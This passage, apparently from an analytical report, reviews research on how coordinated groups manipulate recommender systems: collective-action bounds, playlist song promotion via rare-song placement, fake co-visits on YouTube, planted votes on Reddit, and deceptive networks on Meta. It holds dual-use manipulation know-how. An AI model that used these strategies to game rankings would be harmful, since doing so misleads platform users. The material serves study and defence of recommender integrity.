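The four designs only partly support the idea that new users are the easiest to reach. A new user has no history to offset signals from other users, so her recommendations depend completely on what others did. But those recommendations may be based on evidence that a small group can't change.

TikTok (2023) says that it asks new users to choose categories of interest, and first shows those who don't a generalized feed of popular videos. It also says that videos that are newly uploaded, under review or meant to increase traffic artificially may be ineligible for recommendation. Nobody outside the company can check how strictly it applies these rules. If its description is accurate, the first screen contains mostly videos with so many real views that twenty or even a thousand accounts would barely change their scores. A service that opened with the fastest-rising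 uploads of the past hour would leave new users far more exposed to manipulation by small groups.

The risk probably rises a little later, when the system starts to personalize from very little information. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how fast this happens on TikTok, using new accounts they controlled. Each account searched for one topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching only those on the topic. The chosen topic made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and for sports betting, and 38% for fitness. In comparison accounts that skipped every video, the shares were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for each of the other two. A couple of dozen videos can thus shift an account's feed from general favourites to a particular subject.

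*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that the more closely a feed matched an account's interest, the fewer likes its videos had. A coordinated group has more influence over an item with fewer honest reactions, so a user who has just revealed an interest may be easier to reach than one who has revealed nothing. This is an inference from how recommendation models work, and the paper did not test it.

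Data on real manipulation, broken down by how long each user had been on the service, would make the matter easier to settle. The closest study, *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?* (Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera, 2018), uses real suspicious reviews from Yelp and Amazon instead of simulated ones. It trains a latent-factor model once with all the reviews and once without those by suspected spammers, then compares the predictions for everyone else.

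On average, the spam moved predicted ratings by only 0.047 to 0.15 stars. Earlier simulations had produced shifts of 0.5 to 1.5, and Shrestha and colleagues argue that the real shifts were too small to promote or demote the targeted products. But the average hides large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Spammers among users | Other users who got worse recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp restaurants | 20.25% | 26.6% |
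| Yelp hotels | 14.92% | 4% |
| Amazon health | 4.12% | 5.6% |
| Amazon beauty | 3.26% | 0.7% |

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gap between the highest and lowest figures to the amount of spam. The amount of spam can't be the whole explanation, because spammers were more than three times as common among hotel reviewers as among reviewers in Amazon's health category, yet a smaller share of the other hotel users suffered.

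The study grouped users by "reliability", meaning how closely their ratings match the rating a product deserves, which in practice is usually the majority opinion. Spam did the most harm to users who nearly always agree with the majority and to those who often disagree with it. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to two types of spammer. Crude spammers rate very differently from the majority and hurt reliable users, while skilled ones imitate reliable users and hurt those with unusual opinions.

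This seems odd at first because in collaborative filtering an account mainly influences users who resemble it. One possible reason is that the study measured accuracy. If a user shares a spammer's opinion, the spam may distort her prediction and still leave it matching what she would have said.

The study did not compare new users with established ones, and could hardly have done so with its data. In all four datasets, the average user had written fewer than two reviews, so almost everybody was new by the standards of a recommender. The spammer labels are also approximate. On Yelp, a spammer was anyone with at least one review caught by the site's filter. On Amazon, it was anyone who had given a product 4 or 5 stars in a review that readers mostly found unhelpful. These people need not have worked together, so the small average shift may reflect the effect of scattered spam more than that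 of a group with a single target.

New users are plausibly the most exposed to manipulation on services that show them fresh or fast-rising items. The claim is weak for services that start them with vetted favourites, and it has not been tested on real manipulation. An operator can assess its own new users' exposure by checking how many honest reactions the items on their first few screens already have.

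### Why early exposure can last

Even if a group's signals stop affecting the ranking within days, the people they reached may already have acted in ways that keep bringing them similar content. Two studies of live platforms show how early exposure, whatever its cause, can have this effect. Neither study tested coordinated manipulation.

Baumann and colleagues audited TikTok with 42 bots between June and August 2024 and published the results in *EPJ Data Science* in 2026. Each bot was programmed to favour videos about gaming, food or both. It liked every matching video, rewatched it one to three times and followed the creator. It skipped other videos after 5–10% of their length. Most of the bots' feeds shifted sharply towards their assigned topics within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of browsing. On average, the shift came after 66 videos for gaming, 93 for both topics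 combined and 140 for food. Over the full run of about a week, 67% of the videos shown to gaming bots and 52% of those shown to food bots matched their topic.

People give much less consistent signals than these bots, so the change may take longer for a human user. This experiment also had no neutral comparison group, because TikTok removed the bots that had no interests. The experiment by Kaplan and colleagues did have comparison accounts and also found strong personalization within 200 videos, but its accounts gave the system early signals of their interests by searching.

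This means that one video planted by a group can affect what a new user sees later, if the user happens to like it early. But the feed reinforces the topic rather than the video itself. TikTok says it doesn't recommend videos a user has already seen, so the next cooking video will probably be somebody else's. This helps a group that wants to draw people towards a subject more than a seller who wants to push one product. Even in the strongest cases, about a third of the videos in the feed were still off-topic.

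Users can try to reduce unwanted recommendations, with mixed results. In tests by Kaplan and colleagues, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that began to skip them and under 5% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". When accounts started watching cooking videos again, the topic came back in all five runs for those that had skipped them and in two of five for those that had marked them "Not Interested".

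Following an account has a more lasting effect, because its later posts can reach the user without further help from the algorithm. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a field experiment with 4,965 active US users of X in the summer of 2023. For about seven weeks, each participant used either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one that contained only posts from accounts they followed. Among participants who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not significantly change which accounts people followed.

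The new follows changed what these users would see without the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues collected posts from both kinds of feed through a browser extension. In the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than among those who had not switched. This estimate comes from a small subset of participants, since only 599 ran the extension at the end. People who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand may also differ from other users in ways the survey did not record, which could explain part of the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off.

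The participants were active users rather than newcomers, and the algorithm's normal ranking determined what they saw. The mechanism should still work when a group causes the exposure, provided that people like what they find enough to follow its source, which is a demanding condition. In the earlier example of the music service, the group gained 300 extra exposures. If 2% of them led somebody to follow the artist, the artist would gain six followers, who would keep hearing from the artist after the group had stopped and the platform had deleted the group's accounts.

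## The number of accounts needed in theory and in offline experiments

Likes, follows and repeat plays can prolong a group's influence only after its accounts have influenced some recommendations. Published estimates of how many accounts this takes range from less than 0.01% of users to about a quarter. Some estimates come from mathematical bounds, which hold for any data that meet their assumptions. Others come from offline experiments, in which researchers add a group's data to a copy of real records, train a model on the mixture and check what it recommends.

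### A bound on the group's success

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, proposed the model that much of this theory builds on. A firm trains a classifier, a program that assigns a label to each record. A fraction α of the people who supply the data act together, so the firm learns from a mixture:

training data = α × the group's altered records + (1 − α) × everyone else's records

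To plant a signal, the group chooses a mark, such as unusual formatting in a résumé or an invisible watermark in a video, and a target label, such as "high quality". Members add the mark to their own records and give those records the target label. The group's success, S(α), is the probability that the trained classifier would give the target label to a random person's record if that record carried the mark.

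Success depends on three quantities besides α. The rarity of the signal, ξ, is an upper limit on the share of ordinary records that already carry it. The gap, Δ, is how far the target label trails the most common label among those records. If 70% of ordinary records with the mark have the label "average" and 20% have "high quality", the gap is 0.5. Where the mark takes several forms, Δ is the largest gap for any of them. The learner's suboptimality, ε, measures how far the label probabilities that the classifier acts on can differ from the true ones in the data. It is 0 for a perfect learner and at most 0.5. The bound is:

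S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)] × ξ

Solving for α gives a group size that is certain to achieve a chosen success rate, S*:

sufficient α = Cξ / (1 − S* + Cξ), where C = ((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the worst case for the group, no ordinary record with the mark has the target label (Δ = 1). If the learner is also perfect (ε = 0), C is 1. When 5% of ordinary records carry the mark, a 90% success rate then requires at most 33% of the data (0.05 / 0.15). When only 0.01% carry it, about 0.1% is enough (0.0001 / 0.1001). On a service with a million records, these shares are about 333,000 and 1,000 people. With ε = 0.1, the two shares rise to 38% and 0.125%.

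The original version of the paper had a different formula for imperfect learners, which subtracted the same penalty for groups of any size. With ε = 0.1, it could not guarantee any group 90% success. Hardt and colleagues corrected the error in 2024, so anyone who uses the bound should check which version a later paper quotes.

A tiny share can be enough because the classifier learns what the mark means only from records that carry it. About 100 ordinary records in the million carry the rare mark, and the other 999,000 or so don't affect what the classifier learns about it. If the mark always looks the same, the group only has to outnumber those 100 records to determine what a perfect learner predicts for it. The bound requires ten times as many because it also covers marks that take many forms, where a group has to spread its records across the forms and may be outnumbered on some of them.

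Members can't always choose the label. A freelancer controls the text of her résumé but perhaps not the rating that a client attaches to it. In that case, only members whose records already have the target label add the mark. The sufficient size now depends on p, the smallest probability with which any kind of record has the target label. For a perfect learner it is:

sufficient α = (1 − p)ξ / ((1 − S*)p)

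With the rare mark and p = 10%, this comes to 0.9%, nine times as much as before. With p = 1%, it is almost 10%.

It is also harder to make a classifier ignore a feature, because the group has to change the predictions for ordinary records, where everyone else's data count against it. Video makers might want a platform to stop taking length into account. The size of the group that is enough to do this depends on how much the labels change, on average, when the feature is left out. If the average change is 1 percentage point, a share of about 17% is enough for 90% success against a perfect learner, according to Hardt and colleagues' formula.

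Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelance platform. They trained a language model to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with different groups and strategies. Groups that could change both the text and the label achieved near-perfect success with fewer than 100 résumés, or about 0.3% of the data. Groups that could change only the text needed a few hundred. The position of the mark in the résumé hardly mattered, as long as no other résumé contained it. Smaller groups succeeded when the model was better trained, and therefore more accurate, or when the researchers randomized some of the other labels, which weakened the competing patterns in the data.

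These results cover only people who display the mark. A freelancer who doesn't use the odd formatting gets nothing from the group's work, whereas a group that promotes a song wants it to reach strangers who have done nothing unusual. The bound gives a group size that is large enough to succeed, but a smaller group may also succeed.

Outsiders rarely know ξ or Δ, but *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) derives a guarantee that a group can compute entirely from data it holds. Guarantees of this kind can require much larger groups than the résumé experiments did. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) reproduced an earlier test in which the guaranteed success was zero for groups below 6% of the data and stopped improving above 16%. A group whose guaranteed success is zero may still succeed, so experiments are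 needed to find out whether it does.

### How far false ratings distort predictions

The most useful theory for recommenders comes from *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009), which analyzes how much a given share of false data can distort the predictions for an honest user, no matter what the manipulators do or know.

Their answer applies to a class of algorithms that they call linear. If a linear algorithm learns from two batches of data, the result is a weighted average of what it would have learned from each batch alone. An algorithm trained on honest and manipulated data therefore holds two pictures of how people rate things. As a user rates more products, her ratings usually fit the honest picture better, so the algorithm gives it more weight. For ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, with a fraction r of manipulated data, the bound on the typical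 (root-mean-square) distortion over the first n products she rates is:

distortion ≤ √( ln(1 / (1 − r)) / 2n )

With 10% manipulated data, the limit is 0.23 for a new user's first prediction, 0.10 on average over the first five and 0.05 on average over the first 21. For like-or-dislike predictions, these figures are the most accuracy that can be lost. A system that is normally right 80% of the time would still be right at least 75% of the time over the first 21 products, but the guarantee for the first product is only 57%. This supports the view that new users are more exposed to manipulation, at least for this class of algorithm.

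The guarantee is much weaker for a single target. Squaring the formula and multiplying by n shows that a user's total squared distortion can't exceed ½ ln(1 / (1 − r)), however long her history is. A group could concentrate all of this distortion on one product. With 10% manipulated data, the formula allows a shift of 0.23 on that product, or about 0.9 stars on a five-star scale, and with 1%, it allows about 0.3 stars. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that their results don't protect any particular product from a significant shift. A long history may not help either if the group's accounts rate everything except the target just as honest users do, because the user's ratings of other products then give the algorithm no basis for giving the group's ratings less weight.

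Nearest-neighbour methods, such as Lam and Riedl's user-based one, lack even the average guarantee. Yan and Van Roy constructed an example in which half of the data is fake, and every fake profile copies an honest one and adds wrong ratings for the products missing from it. The distortion stays at about 0.24 however many products the user rates, because a third of her neighbours are wrong about every second product.

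They also compared three algorithms on Netflix data, with 4,000 honest users in the training set, 500 films and another 1,000 users for testing. They added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake users, making up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. Each fake user gave top ratings to half of the films. Distortion far exceeded the theoretical limit with the nearest-neighbour method but stayed below it with the other two, one linear and one that becomes nearly linear with enough data. When users had short histories, however, one of these two was distorted more than the other, so the robust algorithms did not protect new users equally well. The experiment is weak evidence of how many accounts one seller would need, because the fake users were numerous and promoted 250 films at once.

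### Promoting a song with a few hundred playlists

The smallest groups with a measurable effect on users outside the group appear in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), a playlist study that Baumann included in his 2025 work. The study used a public version of the model that the streaming service Deezer uses to continue its users' playlists, which recommends the next songs based on those at the start. The model learns the order of songs, so it tends to recommend a song in contexts where that song often came next in the training data.

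They trained it on the Spotify Million Playlist Dataset, a collection of a million playlists that US users made between 2010 and 2017. Each playlist counted as one user. A random 0.001% to 2% of them, or 10 to 20,000 playlists, belonged to the group. Every member added the same new song to an existing playlist and changed nothing else. To measure success, the researchers gave the model the first one to ten songs of playlists it had not seen and checked whether it recommended the new song. Their main measure is:

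amplification = increase in the share of outsiders' lists that contain the song / the group's share of playlists

An amplification of 1 means that a group with 0.1% of playlists gets the song into 0.1% of outsiders' lists.

Putting the song at the same position in every playlist had almost no effect, so the group had to choose the position for each playlist. One strategy places the song directly after the least popular song in the playlist. Almost half of the songs in the data occur only once, so the data may contain no competing evidence about what follows them, and a single placement can be enough. This is another case of the rare signal in the collective-action bound, with the preceding song as the mark and the next song as the label. A second strategy places the song before a song that many of the group's playlists share. The group then competes in much more common contexts, so it needs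 more members.

The table shows the first strategy and a random placement. The last column is the product of the group's share and the amplification.

| Playlists in the group | Share of all playlists | Amplification, random placement | Amplification, after a rare song | Outsiders' lists with the song, after a rare song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02% | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
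| 2,000 | 0.2% | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

The highest amplification was about 25, but Baumann and Mendler-Dünner give inconsistent sizes for the group that achieved it. In their introduction, they say that as few as 60 playlists could reach up to 25, but in their results they give a share of 0.025%, or about 250 playlists. At an amplification of 25, a group of 60 gets its song into only about 0.15% of outsiders' lists, and a group of 250 into about 0.6%. This could still matter to an unknown artist, since an average song that occurred equally often in the training data got only a fortieth as many recommendations.

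Larger groups did better with the second strategy. It began to work at about 0.1% of playlists and reached an amplification of 10 at 2%, or 20,000 playlists. That corresponds to a song appearing in about 20% of outsiders' lists.

The group also needs to know which songs are rare, but it can't see the full training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested Spotify's displayed play counts from 2024 as a substitute, although the playlists were at least seven years older. With these counts, a group of 1% got more than 85% of the amplification it would have got with full information, and a group of 0.1% got about half. Recent counts would probably work better for a model trained on recent playlists.

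Other users lost little by the study's measure. The researchers hid the ends of the test playlists and counted how many of the hidden songs the model recommended. Even for groups with more than 3% of playlists, the new song displaced a hidden song less than 15% of the times it was recommended. Artists at every level of popularity lost recommendations, with no sign that any one artist lost disproportionately. But an artist whose song is displaced loses a potential listener even if that song was not one of the hidden ones.

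The researchers didn't simulate users listening to or skipping the recommended song, or the model retraining on those reactions. The group was also a random sample of all users. Real fans of one artist probably have similar playlists, which would give them a smaller variety of rare songs to use but might make the second strategy stronger. Results also varied between random samples. With 1,000 playlists, the standard deviation of the amplification was 7.4, almost half the average.

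### A simulation where graph manipulation needs far more accounts

Li and colleagues did simulate the later rounds in their CoSimRec experiments. Their main test ran for 30 rounds with 200 artificial users and 1,000 items, and each user received ten recommendations per round. The users' starting histories came from three real datasets, covering news (MIND), films (MovieLens) and music (LastFM). After every round, the reactions of these users and of the coordinated accounts affected the next ranking. The coordinated accounts made a total of 1,120 interactions with 40 target items, concentrated in short periods.

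The table gives the exposure lift as a fraction of all places shown to outsiders. The combined ranking in the last column uses overall engagement, the user's interests, freshness and several other signals.

| Dataset | Random recommendations | Popularity ranking | Combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.084 |
| Films | 0.000 | 0.141 | 0.156 |
| Music | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.394 |

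A lift of 0.47 means the targets took almost half of the places shown to outsiders. Random recommendations showed no meaningful lift, so the targets did not gain these places just by being in the catalogue. The effect is strongest for music, and Li and colleagues hypothesize that this is because people listen to the same artists repeatedly, which lets engagement accumulate.

The results were different for LightGCN, a graph model. Li and colleagues tested it on the same film dataset as in the main test, promoting nine films one at a time. Each fake profile interacted with the target and with some popular films, to connect the target to ordinary users. With injection ratios of up to 15%, the lift was practically zero for every target. At 20%, it averaged 0.002 or less. At 25%, it rose to about 0.035, and all 45 runs showed an increase. Profiles that interacted only with the target produced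 almost no lift even at 30%.

Comparing 0.47 with 0.035 exaggerates the difference between the two tests. The first figure covers 40 targets together, which could in principle fill every place in a list, while the second covers a single film, which can fill only one. If the lists in the graph test also had ten places, the highest possible lift was about 0.1, and a lift of 0.035 means that the film appeared in roughly a third of outsiders' lists. The graph test mainly shows an abrupt change, from no visible effect at 15% to a large one at 25%.

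The 25% threshold doesn't hold for all graph models. In the offline test described earlier, which used a smaller film dataset and no later rounds, the target reached 5.5% of top-20 lists at 10% injection and nearly all of them at 20%. Both tests filled the fake profiles in one simple way, and a better-chosen set of films might work with fewer accounts. Fang and colleagues reported large relative gains from only 1% fake users with another kind of graph-based recommender. The 25% threshold is a poor basis for deciding that a service is safe from smaller groups.

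Models that seem similar can also react very differently. Li and colleagues tested the same coordinated activity on two latent-factor models using the music data. The lift was 0.259 for the model that learned to reproduce the recorded interactions, but only 0.015 for the one that learned to rank items a user had chosen above items she hadn't.

The simulated users are the weakest part of the simulation, because Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate them to real clicking, rating or listening. After the first round, even the exposure figures depend partly on how these users reacted earlier. When the researchers replaced the original click model with one fitted to real news data, the lift increased from 0.085 to 0.102. This supports the direction of the effect, but the fitted model predicted clicks poorly. It ranked a clicked item above an unclicked one only about 59% of the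 time, compared with 50% for guessing.

When the researchers increased the number of users from 200 to 1,000 and left the group's activity unchanged, the lift on the music data fell, because the group had to compete for more places with the same effort. A platform with 200 million users therefore can't use a result from 200 users to determine how many accounts would have a similar effect there.

### When several groups act at once

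Popular platforms host many fan clubs, sellers and campaigns, whose efforts can interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) studies the case of two groups. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the bound of Hardt and colleagues to any number of groups that plant signals in the same classifier. One of its measures of overall success is the success of the least successful group.

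The original bound indicates that a group needs more people when a rival uses the same mark for a different label. In the bound, the rival's records are part of everyone else's data, so they make the mark more common there. In the earlier example, 1,000 people in a million were enough when 100 ordinary records carried the mark. If a rival group of 2,000 also uses it, ξ rises from 0.01% to 0.21%, and the sufficient size rises to about 2%, or 20,000 people. Two groups with different rare marks would hardly affect each other in this model, but in a recommender they might still do so, because both want places in lists of limited length.

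All these estimates assume that members take part. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* instead treats participation as a choice in a game between users and the platform. Its result depends on the majority caring about a badly served minority, so a plan that needs only a few hundred people can still fail if too few volunteer.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The table lists results from the experiments, including Lam and Riedl's early test with star ratings.

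| Experiment | Group's share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, playlists | 0.02% | Song in 0.5% of outsiders' lists |
| Hardt and colleagues, résumés | about 0.3% | Target label for nearly all résumés with the mark |
| Lam and Riedl, film ratings, user-based method | 1.3% of users, about a quarter of ratings | 22 targets fill 11 to 12 of 40 places |
| Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, playlists | 2% | Song in about 20% of outsiders' lists |
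| Li and colleagues, graph model | 15% injection | No visible lift |
| Li and colleagues, graph model | 25% injection | Film fills 3.5% of outsiders' places |

Some of the variation comes from the model. In Lam and Riedl's experiments, a group took over more than a quarter of the places under the user-based method, but the item-based method resisted it. The two latent-factor models in CoSimRec differed by a factor of 17. An estimate for one design may therefore be useless for another, even within the same company.

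The rarity of the context in which the group acts probably explains more of the gap between the playlist and graph experiments. That rarity may be quite different from the popularity of the item the group promotes. In the graph test, obscure, moderately popular and very popular films all needed about the same injection of fake profiles. The profiles linked every one of them to popular films, where thousands of honest users had already left their own links. The playlist group acted right after songs that hardly anyone else had used. This explanation is an inference from the theory, because no experiment has tested both approaches on the same recommender.

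Targeting rare contexts limits the group's reach, because few people outside the group are ever in them. This is why 200 well-placed playlists, though very efficient, reached only one list in 200. To reach one in five, the group had to compete in common contexts and needed a hundred times as many playlists. A small group can therefore have a small effect with little effort, but the playlist experiment offers no evidence that it can have a large one.

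How much a group of a given size can achieve depends on what it knows. With 200 playlists, a group that knew which songs were rare achieved an amplification of almost 23, while one that placed its song at random achieved nothing. A group can therefore need fewer accounts when the service publishes play counts or lets outsiders collect playlists in bulk. The bound from *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* suggests that large groups can learn part of what they need to know from their own members' data, without help from the platform.

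Thorough training makes a model more responsive to rare patterns. Consistent with the résumé results, the playlist strategy became less effective when the researchers stopped training early. Repeated retraining also brings in the reactions of honest users, which can reinforce the group's signals or dilute them. The résumé and playlist experiments leave these reactions out, while CoSimRec uses simulated ones. In CoSimRec's two graph tests, 20% injection worked without later rounds and failed with them. The later rounds may have made manipulation harder, but the tests also used different datasets, which could also explain the difference.

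The same result can look dramatic or trivial depending on which outcome is reported. With 250 playlists, an amplification of 25 puts the song in about 0.6% of outsiders' lists. If each list has ten places, the exposure lift is 0.06 percentage points. A headline would probably use the amplification, but an operator who wants to know how many people saw the song needs one of the other two figures. The success rate in the résumé test can't be converted to any of these measures because it applies only to records with the mark.

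Even a small share of users can mean many accounts on a large platform. On a service with 100 million playlists, 0.02% is 20,000, which would be hard for a fan club to create but not for a seller using scripts. Whether the group needs that many depends on what new users add as the platform grows. If a hundred times as many users also means a hundred times as many honest playlists with the same rare song, the group has to grow in proportion. If new users mostly add new rare songs, as the long tail of the Spotify data suggests they might, a few hundred playlists could still outweigh the honest ones in the contexts they target, but they would reach an even smaller fraction of listeners. An operator can check which case applies by counting in its logs how many honest records support the recommendations in its least-used contexts and how many users those contexts reach.

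## What has been observed on live platforms

An operator can look up such figures in its own logs, but everyone else has to rely on what researchers and investigators have seen on live platforms. In a controlled intervention, researchers add signals to a live system and watch what changes, so they know the cause. In an exposure study, they count how many people saw posts from groups the platform has already caught, but they can't tell what those people would have seen without the group. Investigators start from a surprising outcome, such as an election result, and try to work back to its cause, often with data that outsiders can't check.

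None of the studies described here is a randomised test of whether a small group can change new users' feeds on a current large platform. The closest is a small trial on YouTube, published in 2017.

### Fake visits on five websites

That trial was part of Yang and colleagues' attack on the "also viewed" lists of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site they chose 40 items at random and tried to promote 20 and suppress the other 20. A program on a single computer opened a target and a second item in the same browsing session, so that the site would count the two as viewed together. The program spent about a week estimating quantities that the sites kept secret, then ran the attack for three weeks.

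On YouTube, the program made up to about 2,400 of these paired visits every 12 hours, or about 100,000 over three weeks. The total could be higher if the limit applied to each target separately. By the end, the average promoted video appeared in the lists beside more than 200 other videos, and more than half the attempts to enter a list had succeeded. Suppression also worked in more than half the attempts, but took more visits.

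The 200 or so videos had more than 600,000 views between them. This is a poor estimate of the audience because it includes views from before the attack, when the target wasn't yet in the list. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many people saw it there.

The effects were smaller on the other sites. On Yelp, whose lists had only three slots, a promoted restaurant got into more than 20 lists on average, and on LinkedIn a promoted person appeared in about 15 more lists. On eBay, the program reached fewer lists than on YouTube and failed more often. Yang and colleagues attribute this to eBay hiding its view counts, which made the program waste visits on lists it could not enter. Amazon used view-based lists only for products with fewer than about five sales in a certain period. The researchers excluded products whose lists changed type during the test, so their Amazon results cover only slow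 sellers.

Yang and colleagues used only ten accounts in their attack on eBay and five on LinkedIn, because each account could make many visits. The group's share of users, which most offline experiments vary, is therefore a poor measure of its strength on a service that counts hundreds of visits from one account.

For the trial with personal recommendations, the researchers registered 25 YouTube accounts to avoid affecting real users. Each account watched up to 100 random videos and liked or subscribed to some of them. The program then tried to get a chosen video into each account's top ten recommendations, using only the accounts' public lists of likes and subscriptions. The researchers repeated this with ten different videos. The more paired visits the program made, the more accounts received the video.

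Yang and colleagues say that few visits are needed to reach a newly registered user, but one of their tests used 5,000 visits on 25 accounts. Those accounts also had some history, which the program used to tailor its visits. The trial shows that outsiders could reach particular new users whose tastes they knew, which is easier than changing what new users see in general.

As precautions, the researchers kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies and confirmed that the study was exempt from ethics review. They acknowledged that some real users might get recommendations because of the attacks. They were also unsure how long the results would hold, because Google had by then described a newer YouTube recommender based on neural networks, and the attack might not work on it.

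### What one early vote did

The co-visitation tests had no untreated items for comparison. That matters little when a random video turns up in 200 lists within three weeks, but smaller effects require a control group. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor used one in an experiment published in *Science* in 2013, working with a news site similar to Reddit where readers vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers gave some new comments a single up-vote and others a single down-vote, and compared them with comments they left alone.

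In *The Problem With Online Ratings*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Aral reports that one up-vote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average and made it 30% more likely to reach a score of 10 or more. The average score on the site was 1.9, so a 25% increase is roughly half a vote. A down-vote had no lasting effect. Readers who saw one were more likely to vote the comment down, but even more likely to vote it up, apparently to correct an unfair score.

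Glenski and Weninger (2016) point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that the site sorted comments by time. A planted vote could change the number beside a comment but not its position, so the whole effect had to come from people who saw the number. The next viewer was 32% more likely to up-vote a comment with a planted up-vote than an untreated one.

A higher score could raise later ratings by changing who votes or how the same people vote. The researchers could compare these explanations because they observed the same users repeatedly. The planted votes increased voting overall, which raised scores because most people on the site vote up. But Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the researchers found little evidence that different types of people turned out to vote. The proportion of up-votes changed within the same subgroups of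 users, so he concludes that at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. Up-votes attracted more up-votes under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news.

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes also affect the order in which people see posts and comments. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program randomly assigned an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote to each of 93,019 new posts and 96,486 new comments. It waited up to an hour before voting and recorded the scores four days later. The researchers subtracted the planted votes from the scores before comparing the groups.

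| | Comments on the news site | Posts on Reddit | Comments on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | By time | Mostly by votes | By votes, among replies to the same post or comment |
| Average effect of one up-vote | +25% | +11% | No significant change |
| Average effect of one down-vote | No significant change | −5% | −37% |

Glenski and Weninger attribute the 11% increase for posts largely to the ranking. An up-vote moves a post higher, so more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are up-votes. This explanation is plausible, but voters could also see the post's score, and the researchers recorded scores rather than views. The 11% therefore combines the effect of position with the effect on people's judgement. To separate them, researchers would have to randomise position and displayed score independently.

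The results for Reddit comments are harder to interpret. In 2013, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, Reddit began letting moderators hide comment scores for a while after posting. Where they did, a planted up-vote could not influence readers through the score, which may explain part of the difference between the two sites. The large effect of down-votes probably came from Reddit's default of displaying only the top 200 comments, which meant that one vote could hide a comment in a long thread.

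Most Reddit posts ended with a score of 2 or less, and the average effect of a planted up-vote came mainly from the few posts that did well. The up-vote made a post 7.9% more likely to reach a score of 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. These are relative increases in very small probabilities, so nearly all posts that received a planted up-vote still did not reach those scores.

A vote cast on a post after an hour had almost the same effect as an immediate one, but an up-vote on a comment no longer had any effect by then. Many posts probably still had hardly any votes after an hour. That would fit the earlier calculations, in which a group's influence depends on how much honest feedback an item already has, whatever its age.

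Other randomised evidence suggests that herding has limits. *Culling the Herd* (2016) reports an experiment with a telecommunications company that sold films on demand. The researchers varied the films' starting conditions and concluded that ratings may resist herding better than earlier work had suggested. Customers had to pay for the films and already knew many of them, so compared with a reader glancing at a stranger's comment, they had much more to go on besides other people's ratings.

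Both vote experiments show that honest users can amplify a false signal. Aral notes that if a site deletes a fake rating, the honest ratings it influenced remain. Both experiments planted only one vote per item, so they don't show how the effect grows when a group adds ten or a hundred.

### How many people deceptive networks reached

Measuring how far real campaigns get requires data on what appeared on people's screens, which normally only the platform has. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour*) uses such data from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The study covers 49 networks that Meta removed for misleading people about who was behind them. Meta classified 13 as political influence campaigns and 36 as businesses that used politics to attract clicks.

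The researchers counted the US adults who saw the networks' posts between late June 2020 and mid-February 2021. On Facebook, a view meant a post was visible on screen for more than a quarter of a second. This standard is stricter than counting every item a recommender puts in a list, but a quarter of a second is too short to read most posts. The figures include posts that other people reshared and exclude advertisements.

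| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the networks | 4,101 | 613 |
| US adults who saw their posts | 36.8 million (14.6% of active users) | 3.0 million (1.9%) |
| Total views | 175 million | 70 million |
| Share of views from the most exposed 1% of active users | 55% | 96% |
| Share of viewers reached by the largest networks | nearly 80% by three networks | 95% by one network |

Most people saw very little of this material. The average viewer on Facebook saw fewer than five of the posts in almost eight months, and a small minority who saw many more raised that average. Appel and colleagues also followed a group of volunteers in the 41 days before the election. Among volunteers who saw any posts from the networks, those posts made up an average of 0.3% of their views of political content.

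The largest networks reached most of their Facebook audience through reshares by accounts outside the network. Rally Forge, a US marketing firm that worked for the conservative organisation Turning Point USA, reached 13.4 million people on Facebook. Its own accounts reached 1.3 million directly, while 13 million saw its posts through outside reshares. Across all the networks, fewer than 6% of the Facebook users who saw a network's posts reshared any of them.

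The number of accounts in a network was a poor predictor of how many people it reached. A group from Kosovo reached about 10.5 million people on Facebook with six fake accounts and a comedy Page it had taken over. The Page presumably already had an audience. At the other extreme, eight of the 49 networks reached fewer than 1,000 people each on Facebook.

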